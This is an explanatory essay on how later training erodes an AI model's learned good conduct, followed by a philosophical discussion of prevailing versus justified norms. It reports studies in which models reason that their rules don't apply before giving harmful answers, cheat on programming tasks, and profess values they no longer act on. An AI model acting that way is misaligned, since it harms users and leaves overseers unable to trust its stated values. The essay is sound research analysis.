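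Whether reasons reduce pleasing depends partly on who gives them. In El and Zou's experiment, learning to predict the audience's reasons reduced misconduct in some cases and increased it in others, compared with learning from the audience's choices alone. The audience didn't know the facts, so its reasons could only explain why a message was appealing. The people who write a constitution can explain what a norm is for, but a model could still learn to produce whatever reasoning its grader likes. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help test for this. Researchers could train one model with written reasons and another without, teach both that the grader has stopped caring about honesty, and compare how often each breaks its promises.

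## How later training erodes learned conduct

A language model that has learned to keep its promises may stop keeping them if developers continue training it for something else, as they often do. For example, they might train it on coding tasks with a program that checks only whether the code works. The agent in the caregiver experiments lost what it had learned when the rewards stopped, whereas this model still receives rewards, but not for good conduct.

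*Alignment by Socialization*, by Thomas Brennan of Harvard Law School and Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, models mathematically how long such a lesson lasts. The model comes from evolutionary economics. The experiment proposed to test it on language models has not yet been run, but other researchers have measured parts of what it predicts.

### Copies that share one fate

In the model, many copies of an agent face the same decision. Each copy takes either the task action, which completes its assignment, or the conduct action, which follows a rule that completing the assignment would break. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies in the next generation, and the others produce none.

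Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always taking the task action, but if every copy does that, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards the conduct action.

If a share f of the copies takes the task action, the population grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. These factors multiply over the generations, so long-run growth depends on their average logarithm:

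log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.8. The population therefore grows fastest when the share of copies taking each action matches how often the environment rewards it, a pattern called probability matching. The table shows what happens over ten generations, eight rewarding the task and two rewarding conduct, if m is 2:

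| Share taking the task action | Success rate of an individual copy | Final population, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The 68% is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. Individual copies succeed less often than they could, but the population always has some members that took the right action.

Brennan and colleagues call the growth a population gives up by choosing a different share its regret. If p is how often the environment rewards the task, the regret per generation is

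p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.9, it is about 0.044, so after ten generations the population is e^(−0.44), or 64%, of the size it could have been. If people never reward the task action in some situation, p is 0 and the best share is also 0, so the same formula covers absolute rules as well as tradeoffs.

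Probability matching depends on special assumptions. If each copy had its own independent judge, always taking the task action would be best in the example. If the copies shared a judge in only half the generations, taking it 88% of the time would be best. Ordinary reinforcement learning also aims for the highest expected reward, which favours whichever action earns rewards more often. We therefore shouldn't expect language models to match probabilities, but the model's account of how a lesson wears off doesn't require them to.

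### Three ways to settle a conflict

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in an invented environment with 144 situations. The situations differ in the value of the task, T, and the seriousness of the rule, C, which each range from 0.25 to 3. People sometimes approve of the task action when C is below 2, but never when C is 2 or more.

The task-only policy always takes the task action. It does best in a sandbox, a training environment whose automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Among people, its population lasts 1.6 generations on average.

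The second policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a and b, and takes the task action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(aT − bC))).

The weights that fit this environment best are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. Take a rule with a seriousness of 2.5, which people never want the agent to break. The agent breaks it 4% of the time when the task's value, T, is 2, 29% when T is 3, 78% when T is 4 and more than 99% when T is 6. A heavier weight on the rule only raises the value of T at which the agent usually breaks the rule. Setting the task's weight to zero stops higher values of T from making violations more likely, but then the agent takes the task action at most half the time, even for valuable tasks that people nearly always approve of.

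The third policy learns from experience by keeping separate counts for each situation. If a situation has come up n times and the environment has rewarded the task action k of those times, the agent takes that action with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n).

Here α and β are imaginary earlier rewards for the task and for conduct, which give the agent a starting point (a Beta(α, β) prior). The formula doesn't include the task's value, so a more valuable task can't justify a violation. After 20,000 generations, the learned policy's regret was about one-fifteenth that of the fixed weights.

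This policy ends up doing whatever its environment rewards, good or bad. It also needs experience of each situation. In a new situation, an agent with α and β both at 1 takes the task action half the time, so in practice it would have to recognise which familiar situations the new one resembles.

### How quickly the lesson wears off

Suppose a library robot starts with α and β at 1, and readers reward it 20 times for staying silent in the reading room. The probability that it speaks is now 1/22, or 4.5%. The library then trains it further in a sandbox that rewards only speaking, because speaking gets books delivered faster. After n of these rewards, the probability that it speaks is (1 + n)/(22 + n).

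The last column of this table is for a robot with finite memory, which moves its probability of speaking a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time:

| Later rewards for speaking | Counts everything | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 45% |
| 20 | 50% | 89% |

The robot that counts everything needs 20 rewards for speaking to cancel 20 for silence, and would need 1,000 to cancel 1,000. This agrees with the general result in *Alignment by Socialization* that, when α equals β, the agent's disposition reverses once the number of contrary rewards equals the number of earlier ones.

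Violations start long before that. If someone checks one decision each time the situation comes up, the robot will more likely than not have spoken by the sixth check. Brennan and colleagues calculate that this figure rises to 12 checks after 100 rewards for conduct, and to 37 after 1,000. Ten times as many rewards for conduct delay the first violation only about threefold because the chance of a violation rises with each new reward for the task. The expected number of violations therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of task rewards. The first violation comes even sooner when many copies run. With 100 copies, all of them checked, the figure falls from 37 checks to 4.

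An agent with finite memory has much less protection. At this rate of forgetting, seven task-only rewards are enough to reverse its disposition, even if it had already received a million rewards for conduct. Its good conduct lasts only as long as it keeps returning to people who reward it. But forgetting also helps an agent adapt when people change their minds. An agent that counts everything adapts slowly, and if it starts in the sandbox, it is just as slow to unlearn what it learned there.

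### When to build the rule in

A designer can avoid all this by making an action unavailable. Brennan and colleagues treat this prohibition as the strongest possible starting belief, with β infinite. The table compares three starting beliefs over 139 occasions, with α at 1. In the last column, people want the action 5% of the time, and a group of 100 copies dies out if no copy takes the action when people want it.

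| Starting point | Expected violations if people never want the action | Chance that the group survives if people want it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Even (β = 1) | 4.5 | 92% |
| Strongly against (β = 10,000) | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

The prohibition is the best option if the designer is right, but it is disastrous if the designer is wrong. It makes the most sense when one violation would end the whole deployment, for example because a regulator would shut it down. If people never want the action, 100 copies with the strong belief have only a 25% chance of getting through the 139 occasions without a violation, while copies with the prohibition are certain to do so. Learning makes the most sense where people's judgments are uncertain or likely to change.

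The table probably exaggerates the danger of a mistaken prohibition, because few operators would scrap an assistant for one unnecessary refusal. Brennan and colleagues also consider a case in which a copy that wrongly refuses still produces half as many copies as a successful one. Always refusing is then the best policy unless people want the action more than half the time. An agent could refuse every time while its evidence suggested that people wanted the action less often than that, and change its policy if the evidence changed. This would give most of the safety of a prohibition without making it permanent.

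### Small networks

Actual AI systems don't keep counts, so Brennan and colleagues ran the same environment with small neural networks. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the latest observation, while others used replay, meaning that each update drew on everything they had seen. Each situation came up about 139 times with human rewards and then 21 times in the sandbox. These are the rates at which the networks then broke rules that people never wanted broken:

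| Network | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the rewarded action | 12% | over 99% |
| Repeats its own rewarded actions | close to 0% | 100% |

The counting policy gave 13%. The 12% is about what a network that fits its whole history should give, because by the end sandbox rewards made up 21 of every 160 observations, or 13%. Replay keeps the old rewards in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the network would retain the lesson without them.

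Later training did not erode the conduct of the REINFORCE network with replay, because most of its replay history still favoured good conduct. Even before the sandbox phase, however, it broke a serious rule 69% of the time when the value of the task rose to 6, twice the highest value in training. The prediction networks did so 8–9% of the time.

Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on an open language model. The model would carry out tasks that conflict with a rule, first with people judging its actions and then with a scorer that checks only the task, or in the reverse order. They would vary the value of the task, the amount of earlier training, the training method and the use of replay. They would measure how soon the model first breaks the rule and how soon its disposition reverses.

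### Training a language model to break its rules

In the closest existing experiment, reported in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a language model for breaking rules it had just learned. They first taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as maths problems.

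The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% at that point, and by 120 steps their rate was nearly as high as the original model's. When the researchers kept rewarding the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still reached 65%. Earlier training slowed the erosion but didn't prevent it, as the counting model predicts. But training on a constitution with no rule against harm slowed the erosion about as much, so the delay didn't come from learning that rule.

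Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. The counting model can only describe how likely a violation is, so it leaves out how these models violated a rule while still professing to follow it.

The models with a constitution kept some of what they had learned earlier. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, they learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks.

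### Erosion without any reward for misconduct

Real models can also lose good conduct when nothing in the new training rewards bad conduct. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) further trained several small safety-trained models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. On one set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Chemistry lessons should not affect the counting policy, because it keeps a separate tally for each situation, but a neural network uses the same weights for chemistry as for responding to harmful requests.

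When Minder and colleagues mixed in only 3,000 of the original safety examples, however, the rate stayed at about 2% for every model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise treats the loss of safety as forgetting. It compares several methods for preventing this while models learn maths, sentiment classification and programming. A method that relies on stored earlier examples gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. These results support the prediction that keeping old experience in the training data preserves conduct, though both studies used supervised examples, not rewards.

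The amount of erosion also depends on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers left safety scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made them significantly worse. Rewarding only task success may therefore do little harm when the tasks never give the model a reason to break a rule. *DataRx* (2026) reports that erosion also depends on the model and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models tested, deteriorated substantially even at a low learning rate.

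### Does deeper training last longer?

The counting model predicts that a lesson's resistance to reversal grows in proportion to the experience behind it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that learned conduct was much more fragile than that. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

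When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The mix of examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the number of documents. This suggests that the quantity of earlier training is a poor guide to how long its effects will last, although it isn't an exact test of the counting model, since reading about good conduct is different from being rewarded for it. In conversation, the model that now put profit first endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

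The timing of the earlier training may matter more. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned through fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust. In the chemistry experiment, models that had read reflections on values from the start of pretraining also kept their lead on tests of values but, like the other models, lost their resistance to harmful requests. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on stories about misbehaving AIs also tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason.

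Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that directly rewarding good traits gave a model some protection against later harmful fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, its scores on three broad alignment tests fell by an average of 0.26 less than those of the same model before this training. But they note that the comparison model had not had an equal amount of other reinforcement learning, so they can't say whether the protection came from rewarding good traits or from the extra training.

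The clearest evidence that learned conduct persists comes from agents that use tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models on pairs of transcripts, first to prefer the safer one and then to prefer the more helpful one. The tasks were mostly legitimate but risky, such as changing a patient's medication when the request left out the dose. On average, 84% of the gain in safety remained after the helpfulness training, measured against models trained only to be helpful. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained.

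This asymmetry doesn't fit the counting model, in which rewards for the task and for conduct are interchangeable. Plaut suggests that what the models learned about safety may already have been close to the best policy for helpfulness, but hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training didn't work.

Baines and colleagues also varied the cost of good conduct, which bears on the prediction about valuable tasks. Models fine-tuned on examples that never contradicted the charter followed it about equally often whether doing so was cheap or expensive. When 2% of the examples contradicted the charter, the model followed it less often as the cost rose, much as an agent that gave fixed weights to the rule and to money would. This small amount of later training seems to have changed both how often the model followed the rule and how it weighed the rule against money. A test that used only cheap choices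 would have missed much of the damage.

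## Why a prevailing norm may not be a justified one

Some learned conduct survives later training, but an agent may keep a norm it would be better off losing. For example, a robot might work on a hospital ward where the staff shun anyone who reports a colleague's mistakes. A nurse tells the managers about a wrong dose, and for months nobody will swap shifts with her. The robot sees this and doesn't report the next wrong dose. By the standards of most of the experiments so far, it has learned well, because it has inferred an unwritten norm from a sanction and now follows it.

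The main philosophical objection to learning ethics this way goes as follows:

1. Structure discovery and social reward both learn from what people say, do or reward.
2. What people say, do or reward can be wrong.
3. Therefore, success at this kind of learning does not show that the learned rules are right.

The first premise clearly holds for the robot's social rewards, which all come from the staff. It is less obvious that it holds for text, because a language model was trained on plenty of praise for whistleblowers and may represent the ward's norm as a bad one. But that praise is also something people said, and checking for coherence won't show which view is right, since a coherent set of labels can still be wrong. The premise therefore still holds for text, although a learner with several sources can at least detect that they disagree.

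Someone could reject the second premise by holding that "right" just means "approved of around here". On that view, the nurse did wrong, and so did everyone who campaigned against a popular practice before opinion turned against it. Approval can also change quickly. Railton polled students over several years on whether self-driving cars should swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill the car's occupant. The share in favour rose from 35% to 65%. A machine trained on the early answers would have learned the opposite rule from one trained on the later answers, and at most one of those rules can be right.

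The conclusion follows, but it doesn't imply that learned rules are usually wrong or that approval is no evidence that a rule is justified. The ward probably also punishes people who steal patients' medicine, and that rule is justified.

A community can also give a harmless rule too much weight. Suppose a town requires hats outdoors and punishes a bare head as severely as a punch. The townspeople aren't obviously wrong to wear hats, and silly rules can even help a group practise enforcement, but a bare head isn't as bad as a punch. A robot that had learned only the penalties would allow one punch to prevent two bare heads.

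### Moral rules and conventional rules

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children under about six understand "wrong" as little more than "what gets punished". From the 1970s, Kohlberg's former student Elliot Turiel tested this by telling children about someone who broke a rule and then asking questions like these:

- Was it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
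- Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children distinguish two kinds of rule by their fourth birthday. In typical examples from *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if teachers and parents allow it, "because it hurts", but they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. Turiel called the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional. The town's hat rule is conventional on this test if people accept that the mayor could abolish it.

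Critics dispute where the line between morality and convention falls. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, thought it seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and appeared to treat this as a moral matter. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel's group replied that the Indian participants believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they were condemning a harm. Jonathan Haidt then tried stories designed to involve no harm, such as a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. Participants of lower social class in the United States and Brazil were more likely to treat such acts as moral violations, and class made more difference than city.

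In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues asked whether people always treat harmful acts as moral violations. Earlier studies had mostly used playground offences, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In an online survey of 1,635 adults, some read about a ship's officer who gave a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago, when whipping was common, and about another who did the same in 2004. If people apply rules against harm to all times and places, the date shouldn't matter. Kelly and colleagues found that people did not judge their wider range of harmful acts the way participants in earlier studies had judged playground offences.

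Other researchers have challenged their methods, and the encyclopedia treats several of these questions as open. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment. A paper in the journal *Mind*, also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, keeps the distinction but bases it on the role social practices play in grounding a judgment. Going bareheaded in the town is wrong, if at all, because of the town's practice, whereas punching people would be wrong even if no practice forbade it.

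### Whether approval carries the distinction

A robot that sees only how often and how severely people punish can't tell moral rules from conventional ones. Haidt's study used a question about punishment to identify moral judgments, and Turiel's group objected that people punish violations of both kinds of rule. Kohlberg thought, apparently wrongly, that young children can't tell the two kinds apart either.

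Looking at who gets punished may help a robot tell moral rules from conventional ones. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites evidence that three-year-olds enforce moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group. If the townspeople stop visitors who hit someone but let bareheaded visitors pass, the robot has some reason to think that the hat rule is conventional. But this clue can mislead, since many places of worship expect visitors to follow conventional rules about dress, and a ban on assault would look conventional in a town that let rich visitors hit people.

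People's stated reasons are more informative than their disapproving looks, so text may be a better source than social reward for learning the difference between prevailing and justified norms. But there is little evidence that language models distinguish the two. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that most studies count part of a model as moral if it responds differently to moral text than to immoral or neutral text, or if altering it changes the model's answer to a moral question. Of the studies it cites, only the one by Yu and colleagues compared moral content with another kind of norm. Some supposedly moral components may therefore respond to rule-breaking in general.

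Even a robot that drew the distinction perfectly, and correctly ranked hats below assault, would still hide the wrong dose on the ward. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) says that people call a norm moral partly to claim that it should take precedence over others and apply widely. The staff might sincerely say that betraying a colleague is wrong everywhere, whatever the managers say, and those answers would fit Turiel's moral pattern. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that showing a judgment to be moral, as opposed to legal or aesthetic, doesn't show that it is true, though researchers in this field sometimes write as if it did.

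### From "is" to "ought"

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that observing behaviour can never be enough to show what someone ought to do, because no valid argument reaches such a conclusion from purely factual premises. We can't infer whether to report a mistake from the fact that the staff punish people who do. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, but would then have to justify it with something other than more facts about our behaviour.

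Choosing better teachers doesn't guarantee that a system will learn justified norms. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist and misogynistic remarks. Better teachers would have helped, but psychologists have documented many biases that people don't notice in themselves, such as a tendency to overlook wrongdoing when they profit from it. Professional ethicists' judgments about particular cases seem as vulnerable to bias as other people's. The designer already needs an ethical standard to decide whose behaviour is good enough to learn from.

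Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which ethical principles determine what has to be true for an action to be acceptable, and observation checks whether it is true. Their first principle is that your reasons for acting must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. For a shoplifter, the test works like this:

1. The plan is to take a watch from an open display because the thief wants one and can get away with it.
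2. The principle requires that the thief could still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole.
3. Shopkeepers say that they would respond to widespread theft with tighter security. The requirement fails, so the theft is wrong.

An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner fails in the same way if other drivers would start to ignore sirens. Under a second principle, maximising total well-being, the right action can depend on local custom. Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it, but can be acceptable where everyone makes allowances for it. A third principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

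The hybrid handles both test cases fairly well. Suppose the ward hides its mistakes because inspectors trust a clean record. If every ward did the same, inspectors would stop trusting clean records, so the plan fails no matter how much the staff approve of it. The hat rule is more like the traffic custom. The robot needs to wear a hat only where bare heads upset people.

However, the part of the system that makes ethical decisions would have to follow explicit rules, and the verdict can depend on how it describes its reasons. A thief who steals only when the guard has fainted might pass the first test, since shops would be unlikely to change how they operate in case a guard faints. Another principle would then have to rule out the theft. The hybrid gives observation a clear role, but its principles still need to be justified, and Kim and colleagues don't try to defend them in detail.

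### Conforming first and criticising later

The 2023 proposal to socialise machines acknowledges that approval can be wrong, but argues that conformity comes first in human development too. Children absorb conventions long before they can criticise them, and in Kohlberg's theory only a minority of people reach the stage of judging their society by independent principles. A machine that conformed well would therefore behave about as well as most people, and might learn to reason critically later.

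The proposal acknowledges other dangers besides conforming to a society's bad norms. The machine could adopt the values of a fringe group, and people who show their feelings loudly could influence it more than quiet people. It might avoid disapproval by avoiding people, or by silencing its critics. A robot strong enough to flip a car can't safely learn about violence from people's reactions, so it would need some hard limits from the start.

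The proposal also discusses a television programme that pressured people to commit a murder they didn't know was staged. It suggests that the pressure would have failed if they had known about the viewers, and that a machine should likewise give more weight to the disapproval it expects from wider society than to the views of the people in the room. This would help on the ward if the public would be appalled by hidden mistakes, but not in a country where nearly everyone despises informers.

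The critical stage is much less developed than the conforming one. One suggestion is that the machine should deliberate at length only when social pressures conflict, but on a ward where everyone agrees, they never conflict, so the machine would never deliberate at length. To question a norm that everyone shares, the system would need a way to evaluate norms that doesn't treat approval as the goal. The proposal leaves open whether machines should ever become independent of human conventions.

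### Children who question authority

Railton has evidence that children start to criticise rules much earlier. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an authority figure's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. They also share their winnings with a partner whom an adult has punished unfairly, and try to stop people from wronging others.

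If so, the first premise describes the two machine methods but leaves out part of how people learn, since children also learn from how an action affects others. A child who sees someone cry after being pushed can learn from that even if every adult in the room praises the push.

A machine that learned this way would start by trusting the people around it, but would stop if experience gave it reason to. It would also need to model what other people want from their own point of view and weigh their interests in its decisions. Such a robot could notice that hiding a wrong dose hurts patients, even if nobody on the ward objects. Railton admits that it is dangerous to give capable machines the ability to question their goals, but thinks it more dangerous to build them without it.

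But observation alone wouldn't give the robot a reason to care about the patients. Railton has to build in the assumption that their interests matter, which is an ethical premise. The encyclopedia describes a similar gap in Turiel's theory, in which a child sees that it would be better if the victim were unharmed and infers that people ought not to hit each other. That conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise. So Railton's reply explains how a learner could come to disagree with its community, but not why it would be right to disagree.

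Railton also acknowledges a "dark side" to social learning, in which children come to favour familiar people and then members of their own group. A robot with the same tendency might care more about its colleagues' comfort than about the patients. Railton cites evidence that working towards shared goals can counteract this bias, which suggests the robot should spend time with patients as well as staff.

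### Fitting in with changing institutions

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, objects to the idea that alignment means extracting values from people and putting them into a machine. In this account, groups survive by agreeing on what is acceptable, and they keep revising that agreement through institutions, from supreme courts to everyday arguments about things like who left the milk out. Hadfield argues that a machine should be "normatively competent", or able to join an unfamiliar community and work out what its institutions would accept.

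Hadfield gives the example of a worker who earns a dollar for each box they carry across a room. One day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because they expect that the employer might withhold pay and that other people would think them an idiot. A robot trained only to move boxes would knock the vase over.

To be competent in this sense, a machine would have to track what people punish, and continue to do so after training, because norms can change as fast as those about masks did during the pandemic. Hadfield also proposes digital institutions that a machine could query, such as a service that classifies a proposed action in real time.

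Such a machine would have little difficulty with the hat rule. On the ward, it would consider not only the staff but also the courts and medical regulators, which may protect people who report mistakes. But if those institutions punished reporting too, a machine aligned with them would not report mistakes.

Hadfield doesn't really try to answer the philosophical objection. When an audience member asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield called this "a should question" for society to settle through its institutions, and described the talk as behavioural science. Another questioner worried that institutions can do terrible things and might lose touch with people as machines take over more of their work. Hadfield agreed that institutions go wrong, and cited American rules that let corporations spend money to influence politicians. One of Hadfield's proposals is for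 juries of ordinary citizens to assess whether a machine's behaviour is acceptable. Juries would keep people involved, but the second premise applies to jurors too.

### When communities disagree

Communities can disagree about whether an issue is a moral one. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* gives the example of abortion, which some people consider a personal choice and others a moral transgression. Pooling everyone's approval would mostly favour the larger group. If 80% of a community of 900 and 10% of a community of 100 approve of a rule, the pooled approval is 73%, and the smaller community gets the rule even though 90% of its members do not approve of it.

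Under the socialisation proposal, a machine would adopt local values in most cases, on the grounds that one following a global average would seem like a foreign power imposing its views, and that the widest agreement might be about physical attractiveness, not justice. A machine with local values would fit in almost anywhere, but it would have no basis for saying that any community was mistaken.

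Hadfield would leave disagreements to institutions. A country's laws apply to newcomers as soon as they arrive, and its institutions work out how the newcomers' religious or clothing rules fit with everyone else's. This gives a machine clear guidance within one country, but less when it serves people in two countries whose laws conflict.

Railton expects some agreement across cultures because people everywhere have similar experiences of harm, help and betrayal. Railton suggests that where cultures disagree, people and machines could negotiate terms that benefit everyone. The machines would have to represent each side's concerns accurately, and people too weak to bargain would need some other protection.

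Kim and colleagues' hybrid would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about principles. Two towns with different traffic customs can share the principle that drivers shouldn't endanger people. The Hindus and Americans in Shweder's study may also have agreed that a son shouldn't harm his father, but disagreed about whether eating chicken would harm his father's soul, which no experiment can settle. Abortion is harder still, because part of the dispute is about whose interests count, and a survey of either community would only show what its members already believe.
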